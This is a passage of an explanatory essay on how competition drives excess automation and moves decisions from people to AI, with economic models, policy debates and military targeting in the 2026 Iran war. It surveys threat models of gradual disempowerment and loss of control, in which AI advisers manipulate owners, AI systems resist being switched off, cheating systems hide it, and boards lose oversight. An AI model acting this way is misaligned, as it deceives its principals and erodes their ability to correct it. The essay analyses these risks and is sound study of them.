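|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.061 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 53% | 0.046 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 63% | 0.022 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 68% | 0.006 | 0.52 |

If a firm kept all its workers while its four rivals automated 63% of their tasks, its profit would fall by 0.176 of a wage per task, because it would share the lost sales without saving anything. That fits the Competition premise, but in this model a firm would automate 63% of its tasks even if its rivals automated nothing. Competition leads to excess automation by spreading the lost sales over many firms, even if no firm fears being undercut by a rival. Those sales are lost because workers lose wages, so the argument doesn't apply to a firm that hands decisions to AI but keeps its staff.

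### The prisoner's dilemma

In the example above, firms still earn more than they would have without AI, but in other cases they can earn less. This is easiest to see without friction (*k* = 0), when a firm automates either everything or nothing.

Suppose AI costs 0.8 per task, so that it saves only 0.2, and leave the other numbers as they were. The saving is more than the 0.07 in sales that a firm loses by automating a task, but less than the 0.35 that the whole sector loses. One firm's profit per task then changes as follows:

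| | The other four keep their workers | The other four automate |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its workers | 0 | −0.28 |
| This firm automates | +0.13 | −0.15 |

Each firm is 0.13 better off if it automates, whatever the others do. All five therefore automate, and each ends up 0.15 worse off than if none had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises here whenever *s* lies between *ℓ*/*N* and *ℓ*, because each firm then gains by automating but all of them lose if they all automate.

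### What changes when AI is cheap

With these numbers, the dilemma exists only when AI costs between 0.65 and 0.93 of a wage. Above 0.93, no firm automates. Below 0.65, the saving is larger than the sector's total loss of sales, so the firms would also choose to automate everything if they decided together. At a cost of 0.3, for example, each firm gains 0.35 per task from full automation. If AI cost almost nothing, the saving would always be at least as large as the loss, since workers can't cut their spending by more than the wages they lose.

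Friction slows this down but doesn't prevent it. In the first example, *k* was 1 and the firms would together choose to automate 35% of their tasks. If integration became easier and *k* fell to 0.35, they would together choose to automate all of them. The trap is therefore most serious for firms when AI is only slightly cheaper than people or is hard to install.

This is hard to reconcile with Falk and Tsoukalas's claim that "better" AI makes the excess automation worse. By "better" they mean AI that produces more per task, which they treat separately from cheaper AI. More productive AI gives each firm a further reason to automate, because the firm can take a larger share of the market. When every firm does this, no firm's share grows. They call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

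The effect can be large. In the first example, with five firms and *k* = 1, suppose that customers other than the sector's workers spend 0.6 of a wage per task. If AI produced 20% more per task than a person, firms would automate about 75% of their tasks instead of 63%, while their best joint choice would still be 35%. Profit per task would be 0.017 lower than with no automation. But the proof assumes friction and a sector that is only partly automated. If firms would together choose full automation anyway, greater productivity can't make them automate more.

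The remaining objection concerns workers' losses. Under full automation at a cost of 0.3, firms gain 0.35 per task and workers lose 0.70. Falk and Tsoukalas also consider a planner who gives some weight to workers' income. Here, that planner would allow no automation if a dollar of workers' income counted for more than half as much as a dollar of profit. This may be a good reason to intervene, but it is a familiar argument about who gains and who loses. Falk and Tsoukalas write that "the problem is not that firms profit at workers' expense", but that is the problem when AI is cheap and easy to install.

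### Policies that leave the incentive alone

An agreement to hold back would benefit every firm, but it would be hard to enforce. If the five firms in the first example agreed to stop at 35%, a firm that secretly automated 63% of its tasks would raise its gain from 0.061 to 0.100 per task. Its rivals can't easily observe how much it has automated, and once it has invested in AI, later punishment is unlikely to make it go back. A partial agreement would help somewhat. If four firms acted together, they would automate 42% of their tasks while the fifth automated 63%.

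A universal basic income also fails to reduce the excess automation. Everyone receives the same payment whether or not they have lost a job, so it raises the sector's sales by the same amount however much firms automate. A firm deciding whether to automate one more task would still save 0.70 and lose 0.07. Basic income makes displaced workers better off without changing that comparison. Falk and Tsoukalas add that higher sales could attract more firms into the sector, which would make the excess slightly larger. They also warn against applying this result to every kind of basic income.

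A tax on profits doesn't change the comparison either. If the government takes 20% of a firm's profit, the most profitable choice before tax is still the most profitable after tax.

Giving workers a share of profits reduces automation somewhat, because they spend part of that money in the sector. But even if workers received all the profits, firms in the first example would still automate 58% of their tasks. No firm would share profits voluntarily, since each dollar it gave away would bring back only ten cents in sales.

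Retraining and wage insurance raise *η*, the share of lost income that displaced workers recover. If *η* rose from 30% to 80%, the gap between the share of tasks firms automate and the share they would jointly choose would shrink from 28 percentage points to 8, because the jointly chosen share would rise to 60%. Firms would also automate more than before, 68% of their tasks, because displaced workers would have more money to spend, so narrowing the gap this way would protect workers' incomes but not their jobs. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs and *η* exceeded 100%, competing firms would automate less than they would jointly choose.

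### A tax on each automated task

Falk and Tsoukalas find that only a tax on automation itself fully solves the problem. The right rate equals the loss that each automated task imposes on rivals, *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*), or 0.28 in the first example. This tax reduces the firm's net saving from 0.70 to 0.42. After also subtracting its own lost sales of 0.07, the firm stops automating at 35% of tasks. More productive AI would require a higher rate to offset firms' attempts to gain market share.

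The tax doesn't automatically make firms better off, however. It costs them 0.098 per task on average, which is more than the 0.061 they gain by automating the right amount. If the government returned the revenue to firms in equal lump sums, they would keep the full 0.061. Falk and Tsoukalas think it more natural to spend the revenue on displaced workers, whose losses it could reduce. But firms would need to get back about 60% of it to be as well off as without the tax, before counting anything workers would buy from them with the rest. That makes it hard to present the tax as helping both sides while promising workers most of the revenue.

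Someone would also have to count automated tasks. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll records, compulsory reporting and audits of what firms buy. In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (2026), the economist Raghuram Rajan proposes taxing the tokens a firm uses, which are easier to measure. Tokens are the small units of text by which AI companies bill for use. But an assistant that helps an aircraft mechanic find a fault also uses tokens, so this tax would fall on augmentation as well as automation.

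Rajan would begin by removing tax rules that already favour machines, such as the payroll taxes that American firms owe on workers but not on AI. In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, these taxes are part of what a worker costs, so they increase the saving from every automated task and have the opposite effect to an automation tax.

Scott Santens, a campaigner for basic income, disagrees with the finding about basic income but supports the tax. In *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All...*, Santens (2026) proposes letting firms avoid the tax if they share their gains by offering a four-day week at full pay, lowering their prices or paying a dividend to the workers they displace. This changes the purpose of the tax, because a firm that lowered its prices could automate as much as it liked. If only one country imposed the tax, it might drive automation abroad, so Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international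 coordination or charges at the border.

### Where the missing money goes

The model has only one sector, and in its basic version the owners spend none of their profits there. That version therefore doesn't track where the money that a firm saves on wages goes. In reality, owners buy things, and the money that firms pay for AI becomes income for chip makers, builders and electricians.

Falk and Tsoukalas tested part of this objection by letting owners spend a share of their profits in the sector. If owners spent half, firms in the first example would automate 58% of their tasks rather than 63%, and the jointly best rate would stay at 35%. In the prisoner's dilemma, where AI saves 0.2 per task and removes 0.35 in sales, owners couldn't make up the difference even by spending the entire saving. The gap therefore remains, though the model still leaves out the people who earn a living by supplying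 AI.

Those suppliers may matter a good deal at first. *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation* (Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, 2026) models an economy in which firms must invest heavily before they benefit from a new technology. Total demand and inflation rise at first because the spending comes before the productivity gains. Data from large American banks are consistent with such a boom. Since early 2023, investment credit has grown about 6% more for firms in industries that supply the AI build-out than for other borrowers at the same bank, even though the suppliers' interest rates rose more. A shortage of demand could still follow once the building slows.

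The model also has no central bank. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, agree that AI could cause a slump by moving income away from workers, who spend most of what they earn. But they find that expansionary monetary policy, such as lower interest rates, can turn the slump into a boom, although central banks face a harder choice between inflation and employment in the short run. Monetary policy differs from basic income because it responds to the fall in spending. If it replaced every lost sale, *ℓ* would in effect be zero and the externality would vanish. Firms in the first example would then automate 70% of their tasks, which would also be their best joint choice.

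Fixed output is probably the more serious simplification. In the basic model, firms produce the same amount however much they automate, so when spending falls, prices fall too. Falk and Tsoukalas say excess automation causes a deadweight loss, meaning that it destroys value rather than transferring it. But customers get the same goods for less money, so part of what firms lose goes to customers. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure leaves out gains from lower prices when AI becomes more productive, and it leaves out such gains in their basic model too. Rajan also expects lower prices to increase sales, which would create some jobs.

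The basic model also holds wages fixed. In a seven-firm example where Falk and Tsoukalas let wages fall as automation spreads, the firms automate about 44% of their tasks but would jointly choose 26%. With fixed wages, the figures would be 65% and 35%. Falling wages make automation less attractive, mainly because the remaining workers become cheaper to employ.

Published criticism has mostly concerned a related scenario from the firm Citrini Research, in which white-collar layoffs bring down the wider economy. The economist Brian Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, objects that what happens to a few software companies can't predict what will happen to an economy of 160 million workers and 6 million firms. Falk and Tsoukalas think that including more sectors would make matters worse, because laid-off workers cut their spending everywhere. They do, but whether total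 demand falls also depends on what owners, suppliers and customers do with the money they gain. Falk and Tsoukalas describe a weakness in how markets work, not a crisis under way, and say that the effect may be too small to detect if displaced workers find new jobs quickly enough.

### Workers who cannot borrow

Firms could also automate too quickly without losing any customers. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2023) starts from the premise that displaced workers need time to change occupation and can borrow only a limited amount in the meantime.

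A worker who loses a job now may expect to earn a decent wage again in three years, but few banks would lend much against that expectation. A dollar this year is therefore worth far more to this worker than a dollar in three years. A firm compares present and future money using ordinary interest rates, so it will accept early losses for later gains on terms that the worker would refuse. In the published version, Beraja and Zorzi say that firms ignore that automation lowers workers' incomes just when those workers run out of ways to borrow.

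If a government could perfectly lend to or compensate every displaced worker, it would not need to slow automation for this reason. Otherwise, it should tax automation to improve efficiency, even if it doesn't want to redistribute income. In a 2022 version of the paper, Beraja and Zorzi estimated that the best policy would slow automation considerably and raise welfare by 4%. They also found that slowing automation would still bring important gains if the government provided generous social insurance.

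This argument holds up better than Falk and Tsoukalas's when AI is cheap, because it doesn't require firms to lose money. But it only supports delaying automation. Zorzi has said that the government could stop taxing automation after about 40 years, once displaced workers had found other jobs or retired and younger people had trained for occupations less at risk. If AI could do nearly everything, as the Capability premise states, young people would have no such occupations to train for.

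### Unrest as a cost to owners

Owners of capital may have a political reason to want less automation than competing firms adopt. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) argues that automation raises the share of income that goes to capital, and that greater inequality makes a revolt more likely. Each firm ignores its small contribution to that risk, but a state that represented capital owners as a group would limit automation to reduce it.

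But such a state could also redistribute income, or repress political action and let automation continue. In this model, it prefers repression unless the threat of revolt is quite weak or there is very little capital. As capital accumulates, firms automate more and the state represses more. If the state starts as a democracy, the same process gives capital owners a growing reason to support a coup.

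## Whether competition over time moves decisions from people to AI

The model in *The AI Layoff Trap* depends on lost wages, so it can't explain why a firm would hand its decisions to AI. Since 2019, several AI researchers have argued that competition also shifts decisions to AI, a few at a time, until people keep their titles but have little influence. Parts of their arguments assume misaligned AI, which pursues something other than what the people it works for want. Other parts apply even if AI does as it is told, and these are the most relevant to replacement by design.

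### Institutions that follow measurable goals

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects institutions to become much better at reaching measurable goals, while people's own reasoning about the future has less and less effect. His reason is that machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, and trial and error needs a quick measure of success. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It has no such measure of whether it has helped Bob work out if electing Alice would lead to the society he wants.

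Institutions already use proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people care about, such as the number of crimes reported to the police. A powerful enough search for ways to lower that number would find how to suppress complaints as well as how to prevent crime. Investors would own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but when they tried to use the money to change the world, their advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded. For a while, people could notice such failures and choose better proxies. Eventually this work would also become too complicated for them, and they would leave it to systems that pursue a measurable goal of their own.

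Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, because people would be getting richer and the loss of control would look much like ordinary lobbying. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he compared delegation on this scale to hiring 100 billion employees. He said people could not reverse it, because nearly everyone acting in the world, including the AI systems, would oppose doing so.

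He presents these as the most important problems if developers fail at intent alignment, which means getting AI to try to do what its operators want. The manipulative advisers and the 100 billion unwilling employees clearly depend on that failure. An adviser that tried to serve investors would tell them their money was achieving nothing. But the argument about reported crimes applies even if intent alignment succeeds, as long as the operators' careers depend on the numbers. If a police chief asks for fewer reported crimes, an obedient system will reduce the reports in ways that harm the public.

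### Firms that nobody can slow down

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, describes how competition could remove people from whole companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, software first helps managers by analysing a company's cash flow, workflows and staff relations. Managers then find it can direct their staff without them. Companies that use it close deals faster and the others fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces chief executives. Automated companies in construction, utilities, materials and manufacturing then begin to trade mainly with one another. One of these companies adapts the software to do engineering, which includes improving the management software. Within a few years most of these companies have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement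 packages.

Critch calls this network the production web. Its companies stop using banks run by people because they are too slow, and regulators lose the records they would need for an audit. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them. Courts are little help because they judge competition cases by harm to consumers, and goods are cheap and plentiful. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

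Critch also tells the story with engineers automated before managers, and with banks that automate to keep up. In the bank version, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules grow faster and the stricter ones relax theirs. Every version ends the same way. Critch compares the process to a group of people walking to a restaurant, who will get there no matter who is in front. If he is right, correcting one company's software would achieve little, because another company would take its place.

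The early steps of this scenario, in which a board could lose track of its own company, require only obedient software and competition between companies. Human extinction would require more, because shareholders also need water, and an AI system that served them would warn them that supplies were running out. Each company might still carry on because it expected the others to. But governments with honest forecasts would have a strong reason to step in, and they can regulate companies over much smaller harms. Extinction would therefore require either AI that fails its owners or an extraordinary failure of governments to cooperate.

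### When refusing AI's advice means losing

Ajeya Cotra's *What we're doing here* introduces a blog about the "obsolescence regime", her name for a possible future in which AI makes all the most important decisions. In it, organisations that let AI decide outcompete those that refuse. A chief executive can keep their job as long as they defer to a system with better judgement. The argument doesn't depend on AI being misaligned, because the better a system serves its users, the more they lose by ignoring it.

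Supervisors are under the same pressure. Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence, compares them to police officers, who need cars to catch criminals in cars. If AI makes fraud faster and subtler, auditors may need AI to find it. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra described a similar choice for AI companies that plan to use AI in their own safety work. People can check everything, which slows the work down, or check less and give the systems enough power to take over. Whether the systems would use that power depends partly on whether they are misaligned.

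### What a firm loses by keeping people

All three arguments assume that organisations which keep people in charge fall behind, but how quickly this happens depends on how much people slow them down. Suppose two firms start at the same size, and one gives up a fraction *f* of its growth rate because it spends money on people or waits for their approval, while its rival gives up nothing. By the time the rival has grown *G*-fold, the ratio of the first firm's size to the rival's has fallen to *G* to the power of −*f*.

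| Share of growth rate given up | Relative size once the rival has grown 10-fold | Relative size once it has grown 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 93% |
| 10% | 79% | 50% |
| 50% | 32% | 3% |

In an economy many times richer than today's, feeding and housing everyone might take a very small share of income, so a firm or country that paid for it would hardly fall behind. Waiting for human approval could set it back far more, because review takes up a growing share of the time as AI gets faster. The Competition premise is therefore much stronger for people's part in decisions than for their standard of living, and competition could take away most of their say while leaving them comfortable.

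The calculation understates the slower firm's disadvantage, since it assumes that a firm can keep growing while its market share shrinks. If prices fall to the cheapest producer's costs, a firm with higher costs may go bankrupt before its share shrinks as far as the calculation predicts. However, a tax or review requirement that applied to every firm in a country would disadvantage them only against firms in other countries.

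### Natural selection among AI systems

Competition also affects which AI systems companies copy. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) treats this as a case of evolution. The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires living things. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems differ from one another, developers build new models from the designs and data of old ones, and customers abandon models that do worse.

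Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects selection to favour systems that work without people. His example is a company whose AI writes advertisements from detailed descriptions. After a successful year, the company just asks for a new campaign. Later it might give such a system a bank account and the power to hire and dismiss employees. People check the output carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, the company drops the checks to save time. Firms also give their systems different rules. A system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it, so it will sometimes earn more, and other firms will copy it.

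He concludes that selection will favour selfish AI, meaning AI that behaves in ways that help it spread, often at others' expense, with or without intent. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, applies the word to systems that leave people jobless without knowing what a human is. This definition is broad enough to include a combine harvester. It is therefore easy to show that selection favours selfish machines, but much harder to conclude that they will deceive people or resist being switched off, because AI can displace people without being misaligned but would have to be misaligned to deceive its owners.

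In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) summarises a reply he published in a journal with fellow philosopher Simon Friederich. They argue that AI development is more like domestication than evolution in the wild. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, but breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and they mostly choose friendly ones. Developers, customers and regulators likewise choose which AI systems survive. Fierce competition between companies doesn't have to produce dangerous products. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer because passengers insist on safety. But Boudry agrees with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems reproducing without human control could be very dangerous.

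The economist Tyler Cowen complained in the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* that Hendrycks had offered no formal model. He wanted one in which people copy the AI systems that please them and use contracts to give those systems good incentives. A simple model of this copying shows how much human choice can matter. Suppose 1% of systems cheat their users, and cheating helps them spread 5% faster per generation. After about 94 generations, half of all systems would cheat. But if users caught and withdrew 5% of the cheating systems in each generation, cheating would slowly die out.

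Modest vigilance can therefore protect users from systems that cheat them, at least until the systems learn to hide it, but it doesn't protect anyone else. An employer that replaces its staff with AI is like the breeder in Boudry's comparison, because the AI does what the employer selected it to do. Boudry mentions breeds that people selected for aggression towards other animals but not towards their owners. So while domestication is a good reply to the claim that AI will turn on its owners, it is a poor reply to the claim that owners will use AI to replace other people.

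In a 2026 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels draw a similar distinction. In their breeder scenarios, people control reproduction and set the criteria for selection. In their ecosystem scenarios, selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls. They warn that evolving AI could become dangerous long before it matched human intelligence. This is plausible, since bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics without any intelligence.

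In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry welcomes the paper but argues that AI is further from the ecosystem scenario than the paper suggests. Companies do still decide which models to train and release. If they leave more of those decisions to AI, it will be harder to distinguish AI development from that scenario.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend the argument from companies to whole societies. People influence institutions explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions need people to function. Kulveit and colleagues think that the implicit influence matters more and that people overlook it because they have never seen an economy or a state without it.

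In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and for over a century around 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. The economy mostly consists of people making things for other people, who can pay because they work. If AI does the work, people lose the wages they spend. Businesses may then sell less to households and more to one another, such as computing infrastructure. Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment that could result. In the relative form, people stay rich or get richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the absolute form, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials until people struggle to meet basic needs.

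Culture has depended on people in a similar way. Beliefs and practices needed people to carry them, so those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. AI can produce and pass on ideas without human carriers. An early example is Sydney, a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on in 2023. Users posted the conversations online, and they became part of later models' training data. Even Llama 3.1, another company's model, would imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the pattern survived partly because machines reproduce it so easily.

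States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights, and that even dictators need security forces whose members might refuse an order. Their closest real example is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. Elections might continue, but politicians would use AI to draft new laws and even to find out what the existing law was.

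These institutions might fail to correct each other. Voters could tax AI companies and share out the money, for example, but this would give the state economic leverage over its citizens just as it stopped depending on them. Companies could also use their new wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

All of this could happen without AI seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues write that institutions can drift away from human interests even while each system follows its instructions. Their argument is strongest for relative disempowerment, which requires only obedient AI and the incentives that companies and governments already have. Absolute disempowerment is harder to explain without misalignment. People with honest and highly capable advisers would learn early that they were losing control of their food supply. They would go hungry only if they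 had lost the power to act while they were still prosperous and saw no need to use it.

### Keeping authority without doing the work

One objection is that authority doesn't depend on work. Retired people own shares, vote and go to court, and an heir can control a company without knowing how to run it. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government with income that doesn't depend on its citizens' work won't automatically ignore them.

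These examples are weaker than they appear. Retired people live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and Norway still needs its citizens to work and pay taxes. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital doesn't preserve power when technology changes quickly. English landowners were powerful when the industrial revolution began, but they lost power to entrepreneurs. But losing influence doesn't mean losing a livelihood, so this history supports the claim of relative disempowerment much better than the claim of absolute disempowerment.

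Courts and voters also need someone to carry out their decisions. If machines replace the police, it matters a great deal whether the machines obey the law or whoever holds office. Neither competition nor making AI obedient settles which one they obey. The model in *Automation and Repression* supports the worry about repressive states, but the people who gain power in it are capital owners, who still make the decisions.

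Hitzig and a co-author (2025) reach a related conclusion with a formal model of decision rights in firms and societies. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because the necessary knowledge is scattered among many people. AI can record knowledge that only local people used to have, and it can help those at the centre process far more of it. Both changes weaken the case for leaving decisions to local managers. A shop manager may therefore lose decisions to an executive with better software, which would concentrate decision-making in fewer people.

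The pace of change matters too. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes the invention of AI methods from their adoption and considers highly consequential tasks separately. If organisations adopt AI slowly for their most important decisions, legislatures and courts have more time to respond. But they have little reason to use that time if the change is slow and makes people richer.

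### A board that never overrules its AI

Suppose a company's board can overrule its AI on anything. The AI handles hiring, prices and investment, and in ten years the directors have never had reason to reverse one of its decisions. They have formal authority, the recognised right to decide. Whether they also have effective authority, meaning control over what the company does, depends on what would happen if they wanted something different.

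The directors might decide to keep a factory open for the sake of the town around it, at a loss of $2 million a year. If the AI accepts this and plans around it, the directors have been in charge all along, and they never intervened because the AI was doing what they wanted. They have given up thousands of decisions about how to run the company but still decide what it is for.

The order might instead bankrupt the company, because its rivals have no such factory to support. The directors would then have very little choice, though a board with human managers could face the same problem. AI makes the problem worse if it lets rivals cut their costs further.

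The directors might also never think of the factory at all. The AI writes their reports and draws up their options, and nobody else at the company still knows enough to suggest others. A system instructed to report whatever affects profit would leave out the town without intending to deceive. The directors would see no grounds to object, even if there were some. In this case the AI decides, within limits set by whoever wrote its instructions.

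All of these boards would have the same legal powers, and none would ever have used them. The directors could find out more about how much control they still had by paying an outsider to list other options, or by occasionally ordering something the AI had not recommended. Christiano imagines military leaders who discover too late that they have lost control, when their forces ignore an order. But such tests take time and money, and a board that has found nothing wrong in ten years will struggle to justify them to its shareholders.

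## Military and national pressure to hand decisions to AI

The Competition premise should be strongest where security is at stake, because a country that makes decisions too slowly in wartime can lose the war, which is worse than a firm losing customers. There is also no authority above governments that can make them all slow down together, as a government can with its firms.

### Acting on old information

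Officers call the steps from finding a target to striking it the kill chain. Suppose a drone spots a missile launcher, which then drives off at 40 kilometres an hour. Ten seconds later the launcher is about 110 metres away. After 15 minutes it could be 10 kilometres away, and the area to search is 8,100 times as large as it was after ten seconds. An army that waits 15 minutes for a commander's approval acts on outdated information. An opponent that needs only seconds can move or fire again before the approval arrives. Each side has a reason to drop its own approvals in case the other does so first.

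American commanders already talk about speed in this way. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as saying that AI helps leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports Cooper's account that AI cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. An Air Force general said that threat warnings now reach pilots in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. In this last example, pilots still decide what to do, but with more recent information.

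The argument is strongest for incoming missiles and moving targets. A barracks stays in place, so an attacker loses much less by waiting an hour for approval.

### A model of racing states

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI, in which caution slows a team down. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

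A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The higher *μ* is, the more skill decides the race and the less a team gains by taking risks. The model is about accidents, but it also fits delegation if *s* stands for how much human checking a government keeps.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *seε*/*μ*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and teams choose full safety if this value is at least 1. If there are two teams and *e* and *μ* are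 both 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and half of all races end in disaster.

The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
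| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams and when skill plays a larger role. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Surprisingly, information about capabilities increases the risk of disaster. When everyone knows every team's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by *e*. A leader 0.1 ahead of a bitter enemy (*e* = 1) therefore chooses a safety level of 10%, which leaves a 90% chance of disaster. Teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, can't react to a close rival. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends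 on the race, as the second and third rows show.

The information in the model is about how capable rivals are, so the result doesn't necessarily count against letting rival states inspect each other. Armstrong and colleagues don't study what happens if teams can verify each other's precautions, though they do note that secrecy can get in the way of trust and agreements. In the model, whoever finishes first gets everything, which suits a race to build superintelligence much better than it suits most wars.

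### How states could come to depend on AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a slower process called the erosion of control. (Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta.) In this process, AI systems first handle emails and paperwork, then supervise departments and supply chains. Organisations need still more AI to keep up with the pace of AI-run work. People lose the skills they would need to take the work back, and switching the systems off becomes as disruptive as shutting down a power grid.

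The commercial half of this argument resembles the stories Critch and Cotra tell about firms. The military half is that a state could not remove AI from its forces without leaving itself outmatched. This matters because governments are supposed to restrain companies that automate too much, and they have less reason to do so if they are in a race of their own.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn about the erosion of control, yet in the same strategy they call AI-enabled weapons and the careful integration of AI into military command "increasingly essential", which shows how strong the pressure is. Their scenario is plausible, but they offer little evidence that it is under way. An army could depend on AI to analyse intelligence and still let its commanders decide how to act on the results.

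### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Washington Institute reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days. They relied on the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the best-placed unit to strike each target and drew up ways to attack it. Anthropic's Claude scanned and summarised documents for the system.

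On the first day, a strike hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. According to O'Connor, it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and reporters have given several accounts of the cause.

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former officers and people familiar with the campaign, who told him in March that the school stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound. The compound was probably on a target list the military had built over decades. Analysts missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, and missed or failed to record public information about the school. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

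Later reports blame the way the military used its software. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that, for the sake of "expediency", officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's own targeting software. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person made the final decision.

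All of this could be true if an out-of-date record went into a database, Maven turned it into a recommendation, and an officer approved it without rechecking the record. A human would then have been in the loop, but the approval would have added no safeguard.

### How much judgement the pace allowed

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, far too fast for one person to review them all, but a team could divide the work. Checking each target for ten minutes would take 167 hours, or 21 people working one eight-hour shift each. An hour per target would take 125 people, which is not many for the American military.

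By Albergotti's account, reviewers would have looked over targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and the target list was years old. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review a target is "exceedingly small". That may be true of the time each reviewer had, but commanders decide how many reviewers to assign and which warnings they must follow.

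The argument about moving targets was no reason to skip a check on the school, because a building doesn't move. Holding back one building to check it would hardly have weakened the attack, although a large surprise attack does have military value because a surprise only works once. The pressure at Minab seems to have come from wanting a great many targets, which AI made easy to produce.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts want software that compares targets with public services such as Google Maps and passes anything odd to a person. Such software could well have flagged the school. It also fits the pattern that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, in which people respond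 to having more AI output than they can check by using more AI.

Faster targeting didn't clearly produce a better result in the war. Cooper said American forces met their objectives in under 40 days. In July he reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but in November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. If he is right, AI had a large advantage in choosing targets but little in deciding what the strikes should achieve.

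### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

While the military was using Claude in Maven, it was also disputing with Anthropic how else it could use the model. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

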